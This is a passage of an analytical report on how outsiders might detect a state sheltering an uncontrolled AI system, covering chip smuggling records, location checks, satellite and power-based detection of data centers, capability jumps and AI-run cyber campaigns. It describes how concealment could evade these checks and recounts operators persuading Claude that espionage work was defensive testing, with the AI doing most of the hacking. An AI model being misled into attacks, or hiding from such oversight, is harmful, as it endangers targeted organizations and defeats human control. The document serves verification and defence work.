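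The new licenses should nonetheless produce better records of who buys chips in the five added countries. Such records are still poor in Malaysia, which has required permits for shipping US-designed AI chips out of the country since 2025. On December 1, 2026, a Malaysian minister said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers. Malaysia asked the United States for the importers' names, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). US enforcement is also limited. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars of chips in four federal cases with the small budget of the agency that polices the trade.

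*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter system, in which governments would locate existing chips, track every new one, and ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. This limit would cover almost any cluster able to run a model like K3. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

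### Checking where a chip is

Outsiders currently confirm a chip's location mostly by sending someone to look. Inspections uncovered the discrepancy at Megaspeed, but the allegations in the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases suggest that a prepared seller can deceive an inspector. An inspection is also weak evidence of where the chips will be a month later.

A technical check of a chip's location could be repeated every day. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers with a digital signature that only that chip can produce, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away,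 because congestion or an indirect route may have caused the delay.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed mandatory location checks for exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that can report where a customer's chips are, but customers choose whether to install it. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule does not include a location check.

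Location checks would help most with chips that a company has declared and later moves. They could not locate chips that are disconnected from the internet, and a host state might well isolate its cluster for security. If nearly all other chips responded, one that stopped responding would still be a useful lead, since investigators would know who bought it and where it was last, but a missing response is very weak evidence while few owners take part.

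### How analysts decide that an import is unexplained

The basic estimate of a country's unexplained chips is its imports plus any domestic production, minus re-exports, chips in known data centers, and chips in storage or transit.

Suppose customs data imply that a country has imported 30,000 H100-equivalents over two years. It has re-exported 4,000, its known data centers hold 18,000, and another 3,000 are awaiting installation, which leaves 5,000 unexplained. But customs data record dollars, so the analyst had to estimate the number of H100-equivalents by guessing the mix of chips and their prices. If that estimate is off by 20 percent, the error is 6,000, more than the number unexplained. National totals can therefore reveal a very large hidden cluster in a small market, but they are of little use for finding 1,000 chips in a large one.

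Records of individual buyers are more precise than estimates for a whole country. In the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, investigators compared one company's purchases with what it could use or had installed. A cloud company that buys thousands of chips should also have customers, staff, a power contract and some advertising. A buyer with none of these is suspicious even if its paperwork is in order, although it may only be a reseller.

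The timing of an import can also mislead. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose sharply in early 2025, shortly before new US controls were due to start. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst who thought buyers might be rushing to beat the deadline, or Malaysian companies might be processing the goods and re-exporting them. In either case, imports would exceed the capacity of local data centers for a while.

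### Why ordinary smuggling is the main look-alike

A company evading export controls to train a chatbot and a state sheltering an uncontrolled AI system may both buy chips through intermediaries, misdescribe the goods and conceal the final user. Iraq likewise had to hide its purchase of aluminum tubes whether they were for rockets or centrifuges. Concealment shows that the buyer expected someone to object, and under export controls, buying chips for ordinary AI work is enough to cause an objection.

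An unexplained import is stronger evidence in some countries than in others. In China, smuggled chips arrive every month whether or not the state is sheltering an AI, so another shipment is almost no evidence of sheltering (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The same is probably true to a lesser degree of other countries under sanctions. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes smuggling to Russia as well as to China.

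An unexplained import should be stronger evidence against a state that could have bought the chips legally, because such a state has fewer ordinary reasons to hide the purchase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of states sheltering an AI would make an unexplained import of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents in a given year, while the rest would use chips they already had or rented. If 20 percent of sanctioned states not sheltering an AI also make such an import, the likelihood ratio is 2. If only 2 percent of unsanctioned states not sheltering one do, the ratio is 20. If the chance that a state is sheltering an AI were 1 in 1,000 beforehand, the import would raise it to about 1 in 500 for a sanctioned state and 1 in 50 for an unsanctioned one.

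An unsanctioned host state also has the easier option of importing the chips openly for a national AI program. Nvidia made 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025 from such programs, mostly in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. An announced order with a real license, a real building and a plausible budget could include a few thousand chips for a sheltered system. Customs data would then match the published plans, so the import would not be unexplained.

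## Data-center construction and power draw

A host state has to house, power and cool its chips, whether it imports them openly or smuggles them. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so sites that draw more power need more cooling equipment. At large sites, most of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Private researchers can now use these images to estimate a known site's computing capacity. Unannounced sites are much harder to find, especially if they draw less than about 10 megawatts.

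### Recognizing a data center from above

Analysts usually start with a lead rather than a satellite image. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI data centers, lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and older databases among its sources of leads. A lead may name only a city or county. For example, Epoch AI's staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

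Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters across. New images arrive often enough to show roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. But a building of 2,000 square meters, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, fills only about 20 pixels. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less to recognize the equipment around the building, and pixels of about 30 centimeters to count the fans.

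Construction follows a fairly regular sequence, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets out as a guide for analysts. The table simplifies that sequence and adds the main look-alikes.

| Stage | What pictures show | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare soil, fences, new roads | Almost any large building project |
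| Foundations and steel | The outline of the halls, sometimes the planned rows of equipment | Warehouses and factories |
| Roof and walls | A large, flat, usually pale roof | Warehouses and factories |
| Outdoor equipment | Cooling units, generators, a substation | Cryptocurrency mines and some industrial plants |
| Operation | Parked vehicles and little else | A finished site that is not running |

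Analysts can identify most data centers by their outdoor equipment. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators are smaller boxes in a neat row, usually without fans but sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables, though in China and the United Arab Emirates it is often inside its own building. A warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading docks around its edges instead.

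Some data centers lack these features. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. The reactor at Al Kibar was similarly plain from above until Syria laid its cooling pipes. Nearby equipment can also be misleading. A substation, for example, may serve a different customer.

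### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw, which it calls IT power, and then how many chips that power could run:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The equipment overhead covers everything in and around a server apart from the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products.

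One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit document converts to about 212 megawatts. Under the second formula, a site with 10 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts could run about 4,800 chips, assuming an equipment overhead factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for many servers.

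Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. It had adjusted its model using some of the same data, though, so errors may be larger at new sites. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

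The type of chip matters about as much as the cooling estimate. The table shows IT power divided by computing capacity for four sites. The figures come from Epoch AI's database overview and its pages on two of the sites, *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
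| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199,000 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |

At Colossus 2, each megawatt supports about two and a half times as much computing as at Horinger. Epoch AI usually infers which chips a site uses from who owns it, because it knows roughly what each large company has bought. An analyst looking at a secret site might not know the owner. Suppose the cooling suggests 10 megawatts of IT power, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 20. If the chips could be as efficient as those at Colossus 2 or as inefficient as Huawei's, the site might hold from about 2,400 to 23,500 H100-equivalents.

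Epoch AI's database covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Coverage had risen to 44 percent across 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and was 46 percent on December 3, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79. The database now has 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 157 megawatts each.

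The 46 percent figure is a poor guide to how often outsiders would find a hidden site. Epoch AI prioritizes large facilities. Most of these are in the United States, and many of their owners publicize them. Other sites may be missing only because nobody has researched them yet. Coverage of China is thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI computing.

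### Checking announcements against pictures

The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images add at two sites whose locations were public. In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman and said it had broken ground. A satellite image taken the day before the announcement supported this claim, showing a perimeter and the first signs of a road.

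On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

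An earlier picture of Ajman is more relevant to hidden sites. Taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, it shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing to indicate that they would become a data center.

At the second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A satellite picture from October showed 12, within the 15 permanent turbines for which the company had by then received approval. Campaigners can photograph a site in Tennessee from a hired plane, but a host state could prevent this by closing its airspace.

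In both cases, analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. It considers images more useful for tracking construction than for finding a site or monitoring activity there after it opens.

### How small a site satellites can find

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer released a program for telling data centers from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in a small sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

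A perfect score on a small sample doesn't rule out a fairly high error rate. For example, a program that misses a quarter of the sites it is shown would still recognize 10 out of 10 about 6 percent of the time. Recognizing a building in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centers would be harder to detect below about 10 megawatts because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those with more than 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual enough to deserve a closer look.

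| H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Chance of finding it by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large arrays of towers or chillers | Large industrial plants | High, and hard for a state to prevent |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | Fairly high if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Low |
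| 100 | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | Close to zero |

The ratings in the last column summarize Koopmanschap and Barten's argument and are not measured rates. They say that the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a state is actively concealing them.

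The threshold also depends on power. Nvidia's recent chips might need only about 2.7 megawatts to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s when running a finished model at low numerical precision. (Epoch AI's figures above are for a higher precision, which is more typical of training.) A host with such chips could therefore run roughly 10,000 agents at a site smaller than the largest one Clymer's program missed.

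### What electricity use adds

A data center's electricity demand stays high around the clock, while an office uses much more by day than at night. This difference makes a data center stand out in a utility's records even if the building looks ordinary. A data center's average demand is usually 60 to 80 percent of the site's capacity, according to Epoch AI.

Many other customers have similarly flat demand. Koopmanschap and Barten list cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. Ordinary data centers are common too. The 2023 study that estimated about 500 worldwide above 10 megawatts gave a range of 335 to 1,325, and put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. It probably missed many private and Chinese facilities. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale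 and large" data centers in 2023, although that category may have a different lower limit.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centers, since they also consist of rows of specialized computers with heavy cooling. The US government has identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, and the largest reach 500. A state could claim that a large, hot, windowless building is a mine, and the claim would often be true.

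Utilities hold the detailed records of power use, but a host state's utility would probably not share them with foreign investigators. National statistics are easier to get but too coarse to reveal a single data center. Iran's demand, for example, can exceed 70,000 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site would add about 0.014 percent.

A site can also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state with similar technology might be able to power a large cluster covertly. Gas turbines are more ordinary, but they are visible from above, as in Memphis, and need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries. A host might particularly want on-site generation so that nobody else could cut off the AI's power. However, commercial developers install turbines too, often to avoid waiting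 for a grid connection, so an on-site power plant is only weak evidence of sheltering.

Thermal images can show whether a finished site is running. The British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations. The site was a bitcoin mine, which illustrates how little heat reveals about what the computers inside are doing. SatVu launched another thermal satellite in March 2026.

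*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, another commercial provider, describes a 50-megawatt building that had reportedly started up in October 2025. Pictures from March 2026 showed the building finished, with all its rooftop cooling in place, but the company's thermal review found that it was not operating. An analyst who counted the cooling units would have wrongly concluded that computing was taking place there. Both companies sell this kind of analysis, so they have reason to publicize their successes.

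Night-time images are less useful because they mostly record outdoor lighting, and a data center does not need much of it. *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025) uses them to show a power cut across Houston, and uses a related heat-sensing method to follow gas flares at an export terminal, but leaves the heat of data centers to future work. Vibration or noise sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but somebody would have to place them nearby, so they cannot be used to search a whole country.

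### How Iran looked for illegal mines

Iran's campaign against illegal cryptocurrency mining shows what a government with full access to its own grid can find. Subsidized electricity has attracted many unlicensed miners. They hide their machines in abandoned homes, empty shops, farms and disused factories, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). Investigators look for high electricity use and for surveillance cameras in places that seem to have nothing worth guarding.

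They also rely on the public. Tavanir, the state electricity company, offers rewards of up to about $2,300 for tips. In the city of Ahvaz, residents complained after 108 mining machines in an abandoned factory lowered the voltage across the area. Fire departments have traced several fires to mining equipment.

Iranian authorities seized more than 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs in the three years to March 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). These rigs had used about 800 megawatts. A Tavanir official estimated that another 700,000 were still running and using about 2,000 megawatts. On those figures, Iran had found roughly a quarter of the rigs.

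The number of illegal mining machines that Iran missed is uncertain. Tavanir's best evidence came from an internet outage during the 2025 conflict with Israel, when national demand fell by 2,400 megawatts. The company attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines that could not work offline. That is about 2.7 kilowatts per machine, which is plausible for mining equipment. But the fighting presumably also closed offices and factories, which would have reduced demand. Tavanir also has an interest in blaming illegal miners for the country's blackouts.

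WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* reports a lower estimate of about 427,000 active machines, from the head of Tehran Province's distribution company. If all of those were illegal, the authorities would have found 36 percent of them. Officials were still offering rewards for tips in June 2026, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026).

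Most of the cryptocurrency mines are small. The 104 that the authorities found in Tehran Province had 1,465 machines and used about 3.4 megawatts, an average of about 32 kilowatts each. That is about as much as the 32 H100s that can run one copy of Kimi K3. A single 10-megawatt AI site would use about three times as much power as all 104 mines, so it should be much easier to notice. But Iran's investigators had meter records, police powers and help from the public. Foreign analysts looking for a sheltered AI would have none of these, and the government that had them would be protecting the site.

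### Screening a million buildings

Searching a whole country also produces many false alarms. Suppose a country has one hidden data center and a million ordinary buildings. A program that checks pictures of all of them has a 90 percent chance of recognizing the data center and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings. It would produce 10,000 false alarms, and the chance that any flagged building is the data center would be about 1 in 11,000.

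An error rate of around 1 percent is realistic for buildings that resemble the target. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes a program that searched for brick kilns in India. Power plants also have chimneys, and the program misclassified 33 of 4,738 as kilns, or 0.7 percent. After further training on thousands of pictures of power plants, it made one such error. At that rate, a million buildings would produce about 210 false alarms. The researchers could improve the program this much because they knew which type of building it was misclassifying. Someone searching for data centers would need similar sets of pictures of hospitals, cold stores, factories and other buildings with large cooling units.

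Automated recognition of data centers in satellite images is not yet very accurate. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image models on free satellite data with 10-meter pixels. The best one scored 77.6 percent on data centers, on a measure that penalizes both missed sites and false alarms. The same model scored only 38.8 percent on transmission substations, so it would be of little help in finding a data center by its grid connection. The models had to distinguish data centers only from other infrastructure, such as airports and power plants, and would probably do worse if they also had to distinguish them from warehouses.

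Another problem is distinguishing AI data centers from ordinary ones. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a model to do this from public information about each facility. The study uses the results to find groups of sites where AI is more common, but does not treat them as conclusive for any single site.

A search could still succeed despite ten thousand false alarms. High-resolution pictures cost from a few hundred to several thousand dollars each. At $500 a picture, an agency could examine every flagged building for about $5 million. Electricity records, if the agency had them, could narrow the list. A second test that also wrongly flagged 1 percent of buildings would leave only 100 false alarms, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's.

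Koopmanschap and Barten treat pictures and power records as independent, but many buildings would resemble data centers in both for the same reason. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has large cooling units and uses electricity all night. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged buildings have flat electricity demand, 2,000 false alarms remain.

Starting with a smaller area usually helps more. If an informant or a shipping record points to one industrial district with 200 buildings, the original test produces about two false alarms. Analysts found the building at Al Kibar this way, after other reports had led them to the region.

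### What a located site leaves unknown

Even a well-documented data center may have an unknown user, because rental arrangements for particular sites are often secret, according to Epoch AI. It lists Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, as the user of Google's Omaha site, but marks this as speculative.

Knowing who uses a data center would not reveal which model it runs, because the cooling units would look the same whatever the chips were running, and the power draw might too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, though a host state could refuse the inspections.

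An announced data center with a plausible purpose is almost no evidence that a state is sheltering an AI. A large site that no company or ministry acknowledges is somewhat stronger evidence, although a secret military data center would look the same from above.

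## Sudden jumps in a state's cyber or weapons capability

Outsiders could notice the results of a sheltered AI's hacking or weapons research without finding its chips or the building that holds them. The sign is a jump in performance beyond what the state's known people, budget and tools explain.

To recognize a jump, analysts need a baseline estimate of what the state could do with its known resources. They begin by comparing its past attacks or tests with the resources behind them. In cyber work, for example, a large criminal group can put about 10 people and $1 million into one operation, and Iran or North Korea can put in about 100 people and $10 million. The United States, China and Russia can spend up to $1 billion on a top priority. Analysts then have to adjust the baseline for new tools that anyone can get.

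Suppose a state's hackers broke into 20 to 30 organizations a year for five years, then into 90 the next year with the same staff. That is a large jump compared with the state's own record, but if hackers in comparable countries also tripled their totals that year, the expected range rises to 60 to 90, and the state is only at the top of it.

Information about a hacking group's staff and tools is usually patchy, and some of the best comes from leaks. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) analyzes files that other hackers took from an operator linked to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. The files include command histories and fake login sites, and show that the operator mainly stole passwords in South Korea and Taiwan. Analysts can compare later attacks with such leaked material, although one operator may not be typical of the group.

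### North Korea's missiles in 2016 and 2017

The best precedent for a disputed jump is North Korea's rapid progress towards an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). According to the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, the country's largest rocket, the Taepodong-2, relied on a cluster of engines from the older Nodong missile and would have had limited use as a weapon. In *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?* (May 2016), Elleman and Werk still saw hope of stopping the country from developing a nuclear-capable ICBM, but it tested one 14 months later.

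| Date | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|
| April 9, 2016 | Ground test of two linked engines from an old Soviet submarine missile |
| September 2016 | Ground test of an engine with a claimed thrust of 80 tons |
| March 18, 2017 | Ground test of a new liquid-fuel engine |
| May 2017 | First successful flight of the Hwasong-12, an intermediate-range missile |
| July 2017 | First flights of the Hwasong-14, an ICBM |
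| November 28, 2017 | First flight of the Hwasong-15, a second ICBM |

Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, thought North Korea had developed its ICBM too fast to have done it alone. In *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*, he pointed out that no other country had gone from medium-range missiles to an ICBM in such a short time. North Korea's previous intermediate-range missile, the Musudan, had repeatedly failed in flight. He calculated from public pictures and video that the engine in both new missiles produced about 48 tons of thrust, and he identified it as a version of the RD-250, a Soviet design. He concluded that North Korea had acquired the engine from a foreign source.

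The New York Times reported that North Korea's missile engines had probably come through the black market from Yuzhmash, a state-owned factory in Ukraine. CSIS's *Analyst Links North Korean Missile Engines with Ukrainian Plant* reported that Yuzhmash and Ukrainian officials denied this and that several missile experts were skeptical. Pollack wrote in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that both the newspaper and the analyst Michael Elleman had made crucial mistakes.

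US intelligence agreed with Elleman about the engines' thrust and Soviet design but not about where they came from. The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (2017), which relies on unnamed US government sources, reports that the agencies did not think Russia or Ukraine had supplied them. Parts of the intelligence community thought North Korea could probably make such an engine itself, but the agencies had not determined whether it was doing so. One source thought any domestic version was probably developed jointly with Iran. The US Treasury had given some evidence of such cooperation in January 2016, when it said Iranian technicians had worked in North Korea on an 80-ton rocket booster.

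The original RD-250 had two combustion chambers and the North Korean version had one, so somebody had to redesign it. That counts against the idea that North Korea simply bought finished engines. The redesign also required considerable skill, and RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* questions whether Ukrainian know-how could explain such a large effort. No public evidence appears to have resolved the dispute since.

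Elleman, his critics and the US agencies all accepted that the progress was real. But its speed was about equally likely whether North Korea had bought engines, developed them with Iran or worked on them secretly at home, so it could not show which explanation was right. (Debris can be more informative. Parts recovered from earlier launches showed that the Taepodong-2 contained many imported components.)

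The apparent size of North Korea's jump in missile capability depended on the baseline. After the Musudan missile's failures, the country's ICBM in 2017 looked astonishing. But it came only slightly later than US defense secretary Robert Gates had forecast in January 2011, when he predicted that North Korea would have a few ICBMs of limited usefulness by 2016.

### Why design work stays hidden until a test

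North Korea must have been developing the new engine for some time, but outsiders had little to observe until it fired the engine on a test stand in March 2017. The first ICBM flight came less than four months later. 38 North's *North Korea’s Large Rocket Engine Test* (2016) had already concluded from the April 2016 test that the program was further along than outsiders had expected.

An AI that helped design weapons would be at least as hard to observe. It could run simulations on the same chips it used for everything else, and a better design would not show up in overhead imagery until somebody built it. The AI would probably shorten the design stage more than the later stages, because people would still have to machine the parts, make the propellant and assemble the missile. The host's factories might therefore look no busier than before.

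Outsiders might instead see fewer failures. But countries test few large missiles, so a run of successes is weak evidence. If a new missile normally fails half the time, three tests in a row will still succeed by luck one time in eight. Using a proven foreign design would also reduce failures. Some military improvements need no conspicuous test. For example, a state could upgrade its drones' guidance software without a foreign government noticing until the drones were in combat.

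### What investigators can measure in a cyberattack

Cyberattacks happen far more often than missile tests, and many victims have records of them, so a change in a state's performance should appear sooner in cyberattacks. The table lists the features that investigators can measure.

| Feature | What they count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited | Flaws the software's maker did not know about, called zero-days | A state can buy them, and victims may never learn which flaw the attacker used |
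| Simultaneous targets | Organizations attacked through the same servers in the same period | Each victim sees only its own case |
| Speed | Time from first access to data theft, or commands per second | Simple scripts are also fast |
| Hours of activity | Gaps for nights, weekends and holidays | Staff can work shifts and computers can run scheduled jobs |
| Language | Errors, dialect and knowledge of the recipient | Any recent AI model writes fluently |

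Until recently, high values on several of these features at once would have suggested a large team. They are still useful for showing that an AI took part, but they are much weaker evidence of whose AI it was or whether anyone was in charge of it.

### The AI-run campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, the American AI company Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

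The operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

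At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several a second. It relied mostly on free, publicly available hacking tools, so a victim would have seen familiar methods used unusually fast. The AI was also unreliable, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

Anthropic had better evidence than any victim because the model ran through Anthropic's own service. The company could see that large amounts of data went into Claude and much less text came out, which showed that the AI was analyzing stolen material and not just explaining things to a person. If a host state ran an AI on its own chips, no outside company could see this data.

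A year later, AI-run attacks were no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of them.

| Operators | Scale | Speed or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations | AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it |
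| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 organizations | One automated process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Ran for a month on stolen access keys |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | About 200 customers of one breached software supplier | Took login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours |

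Two of the operators in Changsha were undergraduates. Someone who saw only the list of new flaws and government targets could easily have attributed the work to a large, well-funded intelligence service. The activist, working alone, got into a third of the targets. That may be a higher success rate than the Chinese state group's in 2025, but Anthropic may have counted successes differently in the two cases. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

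These few cases are enough to show what a small team can do with a commercial AI, but not how common such attacks are, because the company chose notable ones and sees only the use of its own models. The cases also make the other features in the table of measurements weaker evidence of an uncontrolled AI. The Changsha group had 13 AI agents collecting documents on a schedule while nobody was at work, so activity at all hours does not mean that an AI has escaped human direction. In all of these operations, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to choose and how to use the results.

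Hacking can also produce a sudden jump in weapons capability. The Russian group stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. If Russian drones improved as a result, outsiders who saw only the better drones would struggle to tell whether the improvement came from theft or a research breakthrough.

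### Kimsuky's own AI models

A state that runs open-weight models on its own machines is harder to tell apart from one sheltering an uncontrolled AI system, because no AI company can watch what the models do. In August 2026, the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up such models on a server it also used to control malware. Genians had spent months tracking the group's servers and analyzing their logs.

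The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running AI models locally. Ollama had left the key files it creates when it first starts, so somebody had run it and not merely downloaded it. GPT4All had left a database of the kind it creates when a user connects it to a collection of documents. Kimsuky could use this feature to search stolen files by asking questions about them. The group had also collected speech-recognition software, parts for building AI agents, and Korean-language tutorials saved from blogs.

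Genians found no large training datasets and no newly trained models. It judged that the group was still learning how to add existing AI to its attacks. The logs contain no sign of an uncontrolled AI. The operators typed questions in Korean, translated them with Google Translate and pasted at least one into ChatGPT.

Kimsuky made the discovery easier by experimenting with AI on a server it also used for attacks. A more careful intelligence service would keep its models on a separate network, and a state sheltering an uncontrolled AI system would have strong reasons to do so. The case shows that outsiders can find a state's private AI models, but it isn't evidence that they usually would.

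Kimsuky's AI-written bait documents were polished, and Genians warns that awkward translation and spelling errors are becoming poor evidence of an attacker's origin. But the operators' own typing contained North Korean spellings, which they kept even after going back to correct other mistakes. The notes and searches behind an attack may therefore still help identify the attackers, even when AI has cleaned up the text they send to victims.

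Two of the bait documents had creation times of 5:00:04 and 5:00:44 a.m., 13 days apart, which suggests that a scheduled program made them. Later that month, Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* described 29 more bait files, which were copies of only 11 documents. Some still contained "(temporary value)" where the AI had left a blank for somebody to fill in. The group was producing more documents with AI but apparently not checking them.

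### Measuring a jump against a trend

AI models are the clearest example of how to measure a jump. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Skeptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately.

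For exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and fitted a straight line to the progress of leading models since early 2025. It then asked how far ahead of the line the new model was:

months ahead = (model's score − score predicted by the trend) ÷ usual improvement per month

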